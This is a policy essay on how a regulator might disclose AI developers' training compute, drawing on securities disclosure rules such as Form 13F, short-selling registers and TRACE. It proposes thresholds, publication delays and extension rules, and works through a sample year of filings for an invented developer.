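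A fine can be too small to deter late disclosure. Elon Musk's stake in Twitter passed 5% in March 2022, and he disclosed it 11 days late. The SEC alleged that he saved about $150 million by buying more shares before the price rose. In May 2026 a trust in his name agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Ben-Ami, Glusband and Davis in *Schedule 13D and 13G*. That was the largest penalty of its type, but only 1% of the alleged savings. Fines on that scale in a compute statute would be unlikely to get a developer to disclose a $175 million training run on time.

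#### What would count as a passive holder of compute?

The division between 13D and 13G translates quite well to compute. A company that owns 250,000 chips and rents them all out is in a similar position to an index fund. It has a large holding but does not decide what happens with it. The public has less reason to want prompt, detailed news about that company than about the developer renting the chips. A holder could qualify as passive if:

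- it trains no model above the reporting threshold, alone or with others;
- it does not choose or direct what its customers train;
- it has no right to the resulting models beyond what any customer could buy.

CoreWeave would probably qualify as a passive holder for the chips it rents to OpenAI at Denton, but Google and Microsoft would not, since they train their own models. OpenAI would be an active holder even though it owns very few chips. The regulator could name passive holders once a year, with a broad size range, and name active holders for each large run. Both kinds of holder would still file the same confidential reports.

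Passive status is easier to verify for chips than for shares, because an auditor can check what the chips have been doing, whereas the SEC has to judge an investor's intentions. But a chip owner can stop being passive and act much faster than the share rules allow for. If a cloud company took back a site the size of Denton, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. With a deadline of five business days after the change, the notice could arrive when the run was more than half finished. A passive holder should therefore have to notify the regulator before it starts training, even if the public learns later.

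Some ways around a compute rule resemble a practice covered in the SEC's recent guidance. In July 2026 its staff addressed total return swaps, contracts that give an investor the gains and losses on shares that somebody else holds. A swap alone does not make the investor an owner, but the SEC may treat the investor as one if they use the swap to direct how the other party votes. A developer could try something similar by paying a cloud company to carry out a training run and hand over the finished model. The developer would not have rented any chips, so the rule should name whoever directed the run.

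Firms can also act together without a written contract. In October 2026 the SEC reported on investors who had coordinated through a climate initiative before a 2021 vote at ExxonMobil. The SEC brought no case, but according to The Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026), it takes the view that circumstantial evidence can show an implied agreement. If two developers each train half of what later becomes one model, a regulator should be able to name both on similar circumstantial evidence.

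### Naming short sellers

The EU's rule on short selling has two thresholds. An investor whose net short position reaches 0.1% of a company's share capital must notify the national regulator in confidence. This threshold was 0.2% when the rule began in November 2012. If the position reaches 0.5%, the investor's name, the company, the date and the size of the position appear on the regulator's website or another official site.

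Investors must report by 3:30 pm on the next trading day and report again whenever their position crosses another 0.1% step. *Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2016) gives the example of the hedge fund company Marshall Wace, which bet against the airline Lufthansa in 2015. The public saw a position of 0.59% on 29 October, 0.61% on 2 November and 0.71% on 5 November. Between those dates, outsiders knew only the range the position was in.

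The UK inherited this rule but stopped naming short sellers on 13 July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, now publishes one total short position for each company. Investors still have to notify the FCA privately when their position reaches 0.2% and at each further 0.1%, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes new rules on short selling*. They have until 11:59 pm on the next trading day.

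The British public now gets more information in one respect. The total includes every position of 0.2% or more, according to TradeInformer's *FCA finalizes UK short selling reporting regime*, so it covers the positions between 0.2% and 0.5% that the old public list left out. Those positions could make up a large share of the total. In the German data that Jank and colleagues studied, positions were below the public disclosure threshold on 79% of the days on which an investor had one open. But the public can no longer see who holds the positions or judge whether those investors are well informed.

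#### How investors avoided the public list

The German financial regulator gave Jank and colleagues both the public and the confidential notices from November 2012 to March 2015. Researchers can normally see only what a disclosure rule makes public, so they can't tell who is staying just below the threshold for publication.

They sorted the positions into bands 0.1 percentage points wide and compared the band just below the public threshold with the bands on either side. If investors were avoiding publicity, positions in that band should grow less often and stay there longer. They also looked separately at positions that were at their largest size so far, since crossing the threshold would put those investors on the public list for that company for the first time in the data.

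| Size of position, at its highest level so far | Chance that the investor went on to increase it |
|---|---|
| 0.3% to 0.4% | 42.3% |
| 0.4% to 0.5%, just below the public threshold | 33.8% |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 51.4% |

An investor in the band just below the threshold was 20% less likely to increase the position than one in the band below that, and 34% less likely than one in the band above. Positions also stayed in that band for 26 trading days on average, 22% to 55% longer than in the neighbouring bands. Jank and colleagues found no such effect among positions that had previously been larger, which is fairly convincing evidence that the prospect of publication was the cause.

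Certain investors did most of the avoiding, and some of them never disclosed a position. In an October 2016 version of the study, Jank and colleagues found that shares did worse after these investors bet against them than after other short sellers did, which suggests that the secretive investors were better informed. Hedge funds had also said that companies would stop inviting them to meetings if their short positions were known. In the version published in 2021, Jank and colleagues concluded that secretive investors were protecting profitable strategies from competitors, and found no evidence that they feared higher borrowing costs or being forced to close their bets.

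When these investors held back, share prices took longer to reflect bad news, which harmed everyone else. The paper's first version estimated the harm at 1.0% to 1.4% a month for the affected shares. The 2021 abstract states only that avoidance hampers price discovery, so the monthly figure deserves less weight than the finding that investors held back.

#### What this means for a compute threshold

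The effect is moderate. Even just below the threshold, a third of investors later increased their positions. Similarly, a compute threshold would probably catch most runs above it, though a few firms would trim their plans to stay below it.

How many firms would trim to avoid being named depends on how much they would lose by it. A short seller can stop at 0.49% and still profit from the bet. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by 10% to stay below 10^26 and barely notice the difference. But a developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up 80% of its compute, which no firm competing at the frontier is likely to do. Naming should therefore be most reliable for the very largest runs, which the public has most reason to know about.

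Developers undercounting compute to stay below the publication threshold is a bigger worry than developers choosing smaller runs. A developer might count the initial training and later reinforcement learning as separate runs, or leave out the compute it used to generate training data with another model. The rule should count all the compute that went into the finished model. German officials could see positions just below the publication threshold because investors had already reported them in confidence. A compute regulator could do the same for training runs by requiring confidential reports from 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishing names from 10^26. If a developer then reported a run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, officials could ask how it had counted.

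Regulators would have to ask about each run individually, because there would be too few firms to show statistically that runs were bunching below a threshold. Jank and colleagues had more than two years of notices from many investors, while the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. And no regulator can see avoidance of its lowest threshold, because firms below it file nothing.

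Safety duties should start at the lower threshold, where disclosure is confidential, rather than at 10^26, where developers are publicly named. If both started at 10^26, a developer that kept its run below that size to avoid publicity would also escape the safety rules.

The 0.1% steps are also worth copying. A regulator could publish that a developer had trained a model "above 10^26 FLOP" and update the entry only when the total passed 3 × 10^26 and then 10^27. The public would learn roughly how large the run was, but rivals would not get a precise figure they could use to work out the developer's methods.

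### Access for people with a legitimate interest

A regulator could also show facts about a named firm to some outsiders without publishing them to everyone. The EU tried this with its registers of beneficial owners, which record the people who ultimately own or control each company. In 2015 the EU required member states to give access to anyone who could demonstrate a legitimate interest, such as a journalist investigating money laundering. In 2018 it opened the registers to the general public.

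The EU's Court of Justice struck down that general access on 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*. It found that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection, because anyone could find out about a person's investments, and could keep and spread the information once it was online. The court held that the difficulty of defining legitimate interest, which the European Commission had cited, did not justify giving everyone access. It said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering did have a legitimate interest. Luxembourg and several other countries closed their registers to the public almost immediately.

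A 2024 directive rebuilt the older system with firmer rules. Journalists, civil society organisations and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering or related crimes count as having a legitimate interest. A register normally has 12 working days to answer a request, and approved users get access for three years. The register must not reveal to an owner which journalist has looked them up. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

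The ruling is weak support for secrecy about compute because it protects people, and the owner of a large training run is nearly always a company, which has a much weaker claim to privacy. A compute register that named Meta or OpenAI would raise questions about trade secrets but few about anyone's private life. The ruling would matter more if the register listed individuals, such as the staff with access to a model's weights.

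A compute regulator that grants access by legitimate interest would also have to decide at the start whether approved users may publish what they find. If they may, one journalist's article makes a restricted fact public, and the system amounts to named publication with a delay of a few weeks. If they may not, the system is a confidential tier with more people who could leak. That could still be useful for academics who want to check the regulator's totals, but it would be a poor way to hold a firm to account, because the people who found a problem could not tell the public.

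The United States, by contrast, created a register of company owners that was never open to the public, under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Companies began filing in January 2024, and the Treasury expected more than 32 million existing companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies and their American owners, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business in the country. Confidentiality evidently does not protect a register from political opposition. But much of that opposition came from small businesses, which would not have to report to a compute register.

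### How much should AI developers publish?

Proposals for AI developers range from publishing nearly everything to publishing nothing, partly because their supporters worry about different dangers. The proposals can be compared by how they would treat a single fact: Firm A trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

**Near-total research transparency** is the most open position. It holds that almost all frontier research, including code, experiments and training runs, should be public as it happens, with model weights and some data kept secret. Everyone would know about Firm A's run while it was under way. Supporters mainly want better decisions. When only a few officials can see the evidence, they have to rely on experts inside the companies they regulate, who have a conflict of interest. Publishing the evidence would let outside researchers find mistakes in a company's safety argument.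 Firms would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since their rivals would get them too.

Publishing everything would give secret projects the same algorithms. Supporters accept this, and usually combine the idea with an agreement between the United States and China to slow development, so that there are fewer dangerous discoveries to copy. Without such an agreement, publishing everything could speed up the developers that nobody is watching. Firms might also avoid safety tests that could embarrass them. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether bad regulation or covert development is the greater danger. Naming Firm A does not require settling this disagreement, because disclosing that a large run took place does not reveal any algorithm to copy.

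*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) proposes telling the public when a laboratory first observes a major new capability, as defined in the laboratory's own safety plan. The laboratory would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and if the government made the announcement, it could leave out the laboratory's name. The paper was written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill.

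Firm A's run would stay private under this proposal unless it produced such a capability. This trigger makes sense if capability is what matters, and it would also catch a dangerous model trained with little compute. But it depends on each laboratory's own definitions, which are harder to check than a count of operations. Anonymity also gives a firm little protection when there are about five leading developers. Under the proposal's other measures, developers would publish, under their own names, the goals they train their models to follow and their case that the models are safe, with redactions where necessary.

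Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, when they deploy a new model, a summary of its tests and safeguards. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. They would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction in the public version.

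Readers could infer that Firm A was a frontier developer because it had to publish a plan. They would not learn that a particular run had passed 10^26 FLOP, because computing power is only one of several criteria for coverage and the framework does not require the figure. The rule on redactions would still be useful in a compute disclosure regime. A firm that wants an exception from publication should have to say publicly which field it is withholding and why, so that readers know information is missing. The proposal lets the firm decide what to redact, but a regulator should be able to overrule that decision.

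**Disclosure to investors.** In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose adding AI disclosures to the reports that listed companies already file. Companies would have to disclose AI risks, incidents and their dependence on chip and cloud suppliers when these are material, meaning an investor would care about them. Large private companies that raise money from hundreds of shareholders would also have to file.

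This would name firms, but materiality is a poor test of whether to disclose a training run. A $175 million run could be material at a start-up whose future depends on it, but not at Alphabet, where it would cost less than a thousandth of annual revenue. Even Anthropic's detailed prospectus contains very little about individual runs.

McKernon and colleagues propose a national register of frontier models that only approved government staff could read. They worry that publishing the entries could fuel an AI race, that rivals could exploit details such as model size and training compute, and that attackers could use hardware locations or capability test results. A confidential register would also be quicker to set up, with fewer legal disputes and less resistance from developers.

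Even under this proposal, anyone could look up whether a particular developer had registered a particular model, because McKernon and colleagues want businesses to use only registered models and those businesses need a way to check. The lookup would not show how much compute the model used. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have published nothing.

| Position | Would the public learn that Firm A trained a model above 10^26 FLOP? | When? |
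|---|---|---|
| Near-total transparency | Yes, with the details of the run | During the run |
| Capabilities but not methods | No, only that a developer had reached a new capability, perhaps without its name | When the developer first observes it |
| Anthropic's framework | Only that Firm A is a covered developer | When it publishes its plan |
| Disclosure to investors | Only if the run is material to Firm A | In its next relevant filing |
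| Confidential register | Only that Firm A registered the model | Before public release |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | No | – |

There is a good case for publishing this fact by name. Most of McKernon and colleagues' objections are to publishing exact figures, hardware locations and test results, and an entry that gives only "Firm A, above 10^26 FLOP" reveals none of these. Rivals can usually guess that much once the model is on sale. The EU has already accepted the principle of naming in its plan for a public list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders can compare the entry with what they know about Firm A's chips, and the claim is simple enough that a false entry would embarrass the firm.

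Few other facts about compute are as easy to justify publishing under a firm's name. It is reasonable to publish a chip owner's total computing power as a broad range, because outsiders already estimate it from buildings and power supplies. Publishing supplier contracts and planned dates for training runs under a firm's name would do more commercial harm than public good. It would be valuable to publish how each named firm divides its compute between safety and other research, since this is the figure on which outliers most need pressure, but auditors first have to be able to tell the two categories apart.

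The entry for Firm A would be most informative if the firm never released the model. Companies increasingly use their best models internally before selling them, and a developer might keep one in-house permanently. Anthropic's framework ties the summary of tests to deployment but doesn't define "deployment", and the confidential register requires an entry only before public deployment. A model that Firm A used only for its own research could fall outside both requirements. The training run should therefore trigger the duty to publish the firm's name, whether or not the firm releases the model.

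## Choosing how long to delay publication

Naming a firm usually does less harm when the facts are old, so a regulator can often publish information later that would be unsafe to publish immediately. American financial regulators have chosen delays from 15 minutes to more than two years. A delay of a few months to two years would suit most facts about compute, but details of a site's security should have no release date.

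### Four delays in American finance

| Information | Whom the public record names | Current delay | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share holdings on Form 13F | The investment manager | Up to 45 days after the quarter ends, longer for approved exceptions | Rivals could copy a strategy or trade ahead of it |
| Fund holdings on Form N-PORT | The fund | 60 days after the quarter ends, for one month in three | The same |
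| Corporate-bond trades in TRACE | Nobody | 15 minutes at most for the price; about six months for the exact size of a large trade | A dealer needs time to resell a large purchase |
| Federal Reserve discount-window loans | The borrowing bank | About two years | Depositors might take the loan as a sign of trouble |

Managers who control at least $100 million of mostly listed shares must file Form 13F. A share bought on 2 January can stay undisclosed until 15 May, because the form covering holdings on 31 March is due 45 days later. A manager can also ask the SEC to keep particular positions confidential, usually for up to a year, by explaining how disclosing each one would reveal the strategy and harm the manager's competitive position. The manager leaves those positions off the public form while the SEC decides and, if the SEC refuses, has six business days to publish them. The SEC's 2025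 notice renewing the form kept the $100 million threshold, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025).

Mutual funds record their holdings for every month on Form N-PORT, but only one month in each quarter becomes public (Alston & Bird, 2026). A fund can buy a share in April and sell it in early June without the public ever seeing it. In 2024 the SEC adopted rules to publish every month's holdings after 60 days. According to the Independent Directors Council, the SEC wanted to make it easier for investors to see whether their funds overlapped or strayed from their stated aims.

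Those rules never took effect. The SEC postponed them in April 2025, following a presidential memorandum and feedback from the industry. In February 2026 it proposed to keep publishing holdings for only one month in three (*Proposed Amendments to Form N-PORT Reporting*, 2026). It gave more weight than before to free riding, where outsiders use a fund's research without paying for it, and front running, where they trade ahead of its unfinished orders (quoted in Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update*, 2026). The SEC would receive each month's report within 45 days of the month's end. For a fund with ordinary calendar quarters, officials would receive January's holdings by mid-March, instead of the end of May under the current deadline, and the public would never see them. As of early December 2026, the proposal does not appear to be final.

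TRACE, the reporting system for American bond trades, delays publishing only the exact size of large trades. Dealers have up to 15 minutes to report a corporate-bond trade, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, publishes the price as soon as it receives the report. For trades above $5 million in investment-grade bonds, or $1 million in riskier ones, the public record at first shows the size only as above the cap. FINRA publishes the exact size about six months later. A dealer who has just bought $40 million of a bond can therefore resell it before others know how much is left to sell.

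In September 2024 the SEC approved a one-minute reporting deadline for many of these trades. FINRA asked to keep the 15-minute deadline in June 2025, and an industry group dropped its lawsuit that December after the SEC approved the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Securities Group Drops Challenge Over One-Minute Trade Reporting* (2025). Dealers had already reported about 83% of trades within a minute in 2022, so the dispute mattered mainly for the remaining 17%.

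The Federal Reserve lends to banks through its discount window. Since July 2010 it has had to publish each borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral, released in quarterly batches with a lag of about two years. For emergency lending programmes, the Fed names borrowers one year after the programme's authorisation ends. Totals come out sooner. ABA Banking Journal (2025) notes that total borrowing from the 2023 emergency programme was public that year, while the 9,812 individual transactions came out in March 2025, when the programme formally ended.

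### How much the delays are worth

The best evidence on delay comes from the positions that managers kept off Form 13F. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, examines 1,857 confidential filings from 1999 to 2007 that later became public. Hedge funds made up about 30% of the institutions but made 56% of the confidential filings. The shares they hid beat the ones they disclosed by 5.2% to 7.5% over the following 12 months. *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?* (Aragon, Hertzel and Shi, 2013) also found that hidden positions earned abnormally high returns while they stayed hidden, and that managers were more likely to hide positions that were hard to trade.

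Those percentages do not measure the cost of disclosure, because managers chose what to hide and presumably hid their best ideas, which might have done well in the open too. The SEC's refusals are closer to a test. When a refusal forced a fund to disclose a position within 180 days, the share's price rose by about 1% on average. When funds revealed positions themselves after a similar wait, the price did not move significantly, probably because they had finished buying. Agarwal and colleagues also found that hedge funds took almost three times as long to build their hidden positions as their disclosed ones. A fact's sensitivity seems to depend less on its age than on whether its owner has finished acting on it.

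A developer's wish for secrecy is weak evidence that it has something valuable to protect. *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* studied hedge funds that were secretive towards their own investors and found that they did no better than open ones, and significantly worse than comparable funds during the financial crisis. A regulator should therefore ask a developer to explain how a particular disclosure would cause harm, and not treat the developer's general secretiveness as proof.

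#### Copying by other investors

Frank, Poterba, Shackelford and Shoven (2004) simulated funds that bought the same shares as expensive actively managed funds as soon as the real funds disclosed them. The real funds earned more before fees, but after fees the copies did about as well and possibly better, even though funds at the time had to disclose their holdings only twice a year. Verbeek and Wang (2013) ran a similar test over a longer period and found that copycats did relatively better after 2004, when the SEC made disclosure quarterly. Other things also changed in those years, so this only suggests that more frequent disclosure helped the copycats.

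Shi (2011), in *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance, Fees, and Flows*, used the $100 million threshold for Form 13F as a natural experiment. Firms just above and just below the threshold are much alike, except that only those above it must disclose their holdings. Performance fell once firms had to disclose, which is consistent with other investors copying the disclosed holdings.

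An investor can copy a rival's share purchase in seconds, but a developer that learns of a rival's new cluster needs months or years to find the land, power and chips for its own. A two-month-old chip count is therefore less useful to a rival developer than a two-month-old share portfolio is to a rival investor. The chip count is more useful to a supplier, who can respond the same day by quoting a higher price.

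How often a regulator publishes matters as well as how long it waits. FindKnowDo's *ICI Execs Warn of Increased Risks and Costs from Expanded SEC Reporting* reports that ICI, the trade body for American funds, argued that more frequent data points help competitors reverse-engineer a strategy. ICI has an interest in less frequent reporting, but its argument also applies to compute. If a regulator publishes year-old holdings every quarter, rivals can see in which quarter a firm expanded and how long that was after its last model. They would learn far less if the regulator published year-old holdings only once a year.

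#### What prompt prices did to bond trading

Before TRACE began in July 2002, most bond investors could not see what others had just paid. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) compared insurance companies' trades before and after that date. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose prices TRACE published and by about 20% for other bonds. They attribute the smaller fall partly to investors using the published prices to value similar bonds, though some of it could have come from a general improvement in the market.

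Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) had a cleaner design. They compared 120 BBB-rated bonds, whose prices FINRA's predecessor had begun publishing, with similar bonds whose prices stayed private. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for the published bonds, except on very large trades and for bonds that rarely traded. Trading volume did not rise. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) used the fact that TRACE added bonds in stages and found a drawback. In the last stage, which was mostly high-yield bonds, price differences between trades fell by 24.7%, but trading activity fell by 41.3%.

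Smaller investors probably gained the most, while dealers in thinly traded bonds became less willing to trade. The size cap therefore seems sensible, although none of these comparisons isolates its effect. A compute regulator can do the same by publishing early that a run was above 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releasing the more precise figure later.

#### What the Fed's late data are good for

Ackon and Ennis (2017), in *The Fed's Discount Window*, used the delayed records to study more than 16,000 loans from 2010 to 2015. ABA Banking Journal's analysis of the 2023 loans showed that banks had not rushed to use the emergency programme and that credit unions had been active borrowers. These findings help outsiders understand how lending programmes work and check what officials did, but a depositor in March 2023 could not have used them to decide whether a bank was safe.

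It is harder to say whether a two-year delay protects banks enough. Fed officials warned in 2011 that the discount window was becoming too transparent, according to HousingWire's *Federal Reserve warns discount window becoming too transparent*. Loan data can't settle this, because a bank that avoided the window for fear of later publicity has no loan to study.

### A rule for compute

A regulator should release a fact once its value to rivals has fallen below its value to the public. "Rivals" here includes anyone who could use the fact against the firm, such as a supplier about to renegotiate a contract. If only attackers want the fact, the regulator should compare its value to them with its value to the public.

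The rule becomes easier to use if both values shrink at a steady rate. Let R be the fact's initial value to rivals and P its initial value to the public, and suppose they halve every h months and every g months respectively. The two values are equal after

log₂(R ÷ P) ÷ (1/h − 1/g) months.

Suppose a fact starts out eight times as valuable to rivals as to the public, and its value to rivals halves every three months. If its value to the public never falls, its value to rivals takes three halvings to fall to the same level, so the right delay is nine months. If its value to the public halves every 12 months, the delay is 3 ÷ (1/3 − 1/12) = 12 months. If its value to the public halves every two months, it falls faster than the value to rivals, so waiting never helps. The regulator then has to choose between publishing at once and keeping the fact confidential.

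Nobody can measure R or P precisely, and two reasonable officials could disagree about them by a factor of two, but that would change the delay by only one halving period (three months in the nine-month example). Judging how quickly the fact goes stale is more important.

#### Why a two-year delay cannot warn anyone

Epoch AI found that the median stay at the top of its capabilities index was about seven weeks. Even the Form 13F timetable would be slow by that standard. If a training run finished on 1 January, the regulator would publish it with the first quarter's figures on 15 May, 19 weeks later. That delay is nearly three times the median stay, and a two-year delay would be about 15 times as long as the median stay.

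The confidential tier therefore provides advance warning, because officials learn about a run before it starts. Late publication supports historical research and accountability, as it does for the Federal Reserve's discount-window data. Researchers can then test whether compute predicted capability, and voters can learn whether officials acted on what they knew.

The seven-week figure should not determine every delay, though, because it measures how fast models overtake one another, whereas a data centre or a supply contract lasts for years.

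#### Delays for five kinds of facts

| Fact | Suggested delay | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run: expected dates and compute | Until the model's release, or 12 months after the run ends if that comes first; 12 to 24 months after a cancellation | Rivals use the dates mainly to time their own releases |
| Finished run: the firm's name and a broad size | Until the model's release, or 3 to 6 months after the run ends if that comes first | Rivals can guess the size once the model is on sale |
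| Total holding, as a broad range | 3 to 6 months after the end of the quarter | Outsiders already have rough estimates |
| Total holding, to two significant figures | 12 to 24 months | Large developers keep growing about threefold a year |
| Allocation between serving customers and everything else | 6 to 12 months | Information on costs goes stale within two to four quarters |
| Finer categories of allocation | 18 to 24 months, once auditors can apply the categories consistently | Rivals catch up with a research lead within two years |
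| Site location and owner | Up to 3 months after the firm signs its land and power contracts | The building will be visible anyway |
| Site security, and which buildings hold model weights | No release date while the site is in use | Attackers can use the details as long as the building stands |

The dates of a planned run stop being sensitive once the model is released. If a run is cancelled, there is no release to end the delay, and its entry should be held back longer because it could reveal a method that the firm still hopes to fix.

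The entry for a **finished run** can come out sooner because it doesn't need to include the start date or whether the run produced a useful model. Three months is reasonable if the regulator thinks a rival would learn almost nothing from the bare fact that the run finished. Six months gives a firm more time if it is still testing the model, but keeps the public unaware for longer of a model that the firm may already be using internally.

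The range for **total holdings** is based on how fast they grow. OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, a published capacity figure would equal only 56% of its current capacity after six months, 32% after a year and 10% after two years. If the figure's value to rivals fell in proportion, it would halve about every seven months. A precise figure that started out four times as valuable to rivals as to the public would be due for publication after about 14 months, and a broad range that started out only 1.5 times as valuable to them would be due after about four. These ratios are guesses, and a firm that has stopped growing could fairly object that its two-year-old figure is still accurate.

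The delay for **allocation** data is harder to choose because the finer categories are the most useful to both the public and rivals. Annual averages would obscure sudden shifts that could point rivals to a promising idea, so a regulator could choose a delay at the shorter end of the range for annual averages and at the longer end for quarterly figures.

**Site location** hardly needs a delay once the firm has signed its land and power contracts, just as the hedge funds no longer lost anything from disclosure once they had finished buying. If the firm later closes the site, the regulator can review the security details for publication, but it should withhold any that describe methods still in use elsewhere.

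If the evidence does not favour either end of a range, starting with the longer delay is safer, because the regulator can shorten it for future filings.

### Calendar dates and release dates

The Fed's two disclosure rules illustrate the choice between a fixed delay and one that depends on an event. With a discount-window loan, everyone knows from the day of the loan roughly when the borrower's name will be published. With an emergency programme, the date depends on when the programme ends, so the names could stay secret for many years if the government kept renewing it.

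A calendar delay is easy to administer, and the firm can't influence it, but the same length applies to every project. Suppose two developers each finish a run on 1 March and the regulator publishes after four months, on 1 July. If one releases its model in April, the public waits almost three months longer than necessary. If the other plans to release in August, its rivals get a month's warning.

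Publishing when the model is released solves both problems, because most of the harm ends then. But it creates a worse problem, because the developer decides when to release the model. If the developer kept the model in-house, the run would never become public.

The regulator should therefore combine the two and publish on whichever date comes first. With a six-month limit, the run that ended on 1 March would appear as follows:

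- If the developer releases the model on 10 May, the entry appears on 10 May.
- If it releases the model on 10 November, the entry appears on 1 September.
- If it never releases the model, the entry also appears on 1 September.

The planned dates and expected compute would follow on the same day in the first case, on 10 November in the second, and on the next 1 March in the third.

The regulator needs to define "release" in a way that a developer cannot easily get around. A workable definition is the first day on which anyone outside the company, other than testers and government officials, can use the model. A sale to one customer would count, and so would adding the model to an existing product under an old name. The regulator also needs to define when a training run ends, or a developer could postpone the deadline by adding a little more training each month. The delay could be counted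 from the day the developer first uses the model for work other than testing it, or from 30 days after the main training stops, whichever is earlier.

### Making the delay end on time

A release date does little if officials must still decide whether to publish when it arrives. They may be busy or worried about a lawsuit, and the only pressure on them will come from the firm. Each field should therefore get a release date when the firm files it, and the figure should be published on that date unless an official acts to withhold it.

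Form 13F shows how a reasonable exception can weaken a deadline. The SEC refused 17.4% of the confidentiality requests in Agarwal and colleagues' initial sample, but refusals usually took two to twelve months, and the refused positions stayed hidden for about as long as the others. In August 2007, the hedge fund company D. E. Shaw requested confidentiality and filed a completely blank form. The SEC refused the request in October, but the company had already gained much of the delay it wanted when it disclosed 3,991 positions worth $79 billion, 76 days after filing the blank form.

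For compute, the fix is to make firms request extensions early, for example at least 90 days before the release date. The regulator could then have 45 days to answer. The figure is confidential during that time anyway, so a firm would not gain any delay by filing a weak request. If the regulator misses its deadline, the figure comes out on the original date. A firm that learns of a new threat after the request deadline could still apply, but only with evidence that it could not have known earlier.

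An extension should cover one field, last no more than six months, and require the firm to explain in writing who could use the figure, how, and what will have changed when the extension ends. For example, a firm could explain that it is negotiating a supply contract it expects to sign in September, and the extension could then end with the signing. Simply calling the figure "commercially sensitive" would not be enough. One renewal is probably enough for commercial facts. The bare fact that a firm trained a model above 10^26 FLOP should not qualify for an extension, just as the SEC allows no confidential treatment for the 5% holdings reported on Schedules 13D and 13G.

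The public record should also show when a figure has been withheld. In August 1997, Berkshire Hathaway's Form 13F left out its well-known 8% stake in Wells Fargo because the company had reported it confidentially. Investors seem to have concluded that Warren Buffett had sold, and the bank's shares fell by 5.8% in an hour. An entry reading "withheld until 1 March" would prevent that kind of mistake, although rivals would learn from it that the firm considers the figure important.

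Finally, the regulator should publish how many extensions it grants. Agarwal and colleagues had to find the SEC's refusals by searching the first pages of filings for words such as "denied". A compute regulator could report every year how many fields were due for release, how many extensions it granted and refused for each type of field, and the age of the oldest figure it still withheld. If 12 firms each had five dated fields a quarter, 240 would come due in a year. Twenty extensions, or about 8%, would be no cause for concern, but 100 would mean either the delays were too short or the regulator was granting extensions too easily.

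## Filing and checking one company's reports over a year

Calder is an invented AI developer. It owns 300,000 H100-equivalents and leases another 200,000 from Tarn Cloud, an equally invented cloud company. During the year it trains one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 200,000 of the chips it owns. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run takes

3 × 10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 0.4 × 0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 3.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 44 days,

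or about 210 million chip-hours. All 500,000 chips together provide 1,104 million chip-hours in a 92-day quarter, so the run takes up only 19% of them. Most of the computing that a regulator has to check is therefore something other than the run.

### The year's filings

The schedule below is an illustration, and no jurisdiction has adopted it. It combines the thresholds, audiences and delays suggested so far, and uses the longer delay where the suggestion was a range.

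In mid-March, Calder decides to start its run on 1 July. It has a week to tell the regulator and files its advance notice on 20 March. The notice gives the expected end date (14 August), the expected compute, the site, and who will test the model.

On 30 April, Calder files its first quarterly report. The report lists the chips Calder had on 31 March by type and site, divided into those it owns, rents from others and rents out. It also shows how Calder allocated its chip-hours during the quarter. The same report is due 30 days after each quarter ends.

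In June, engineers find a networking fault at the training site, and Calder postpones the run by two weeks. Its change notice of 22 June moves the dates to 15 July and 28 August. The form is short, but it matters to outside testers who have set aside the second half of August.

The run finishes on schedule, and Calder has 30 days to file a completion report. It files the report on 27 September, giving the run's actual dates, the compute to two significant figures and its counting method. The quarterly report of 30 October shows the run's share of all chip-hours. Calder releases the model on 20 November.

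| Field | Regulator | Other agencies | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned dates and expected compute | 20 March; new dates on 22 June | Model testers and cyber defenders, within days, with compute to one significant figure | On filing, with planning documents | 20 November, with compute as a broad range |
| Total holding on 31 March | 30 April | None | 30 April, with purchase and lease records | "300,000 to 1 million" on 30 September; two significant figures after two years |
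| Chips by type, site and supplier | 30 April | Security agency gets the list of sites | 30 April, with contracts | Site and owner within three months of the land and power contracts; types and suppliers never |
| Allocation in the third quarter | 30 October | None | 30 October, with job logs | Share used to serve customers after one year; finer categories after two |
| Actual compute and counting method | 27 September | Model testers, to one significant figure | 27 September, with job logs | "Calder, above 10^26 FLOP" on 20 November |
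| Site security and location of model weights | Only confirmation that the records exist | Security agency, on any change | Cleared specialists, at the site | Never while the site is in use |

If Calder had kept the model in-house, the public entry for the run would have appeared on 28 February, six months after training ended. The regulator also includes Calder's holding in the industry total it publishes once a year.

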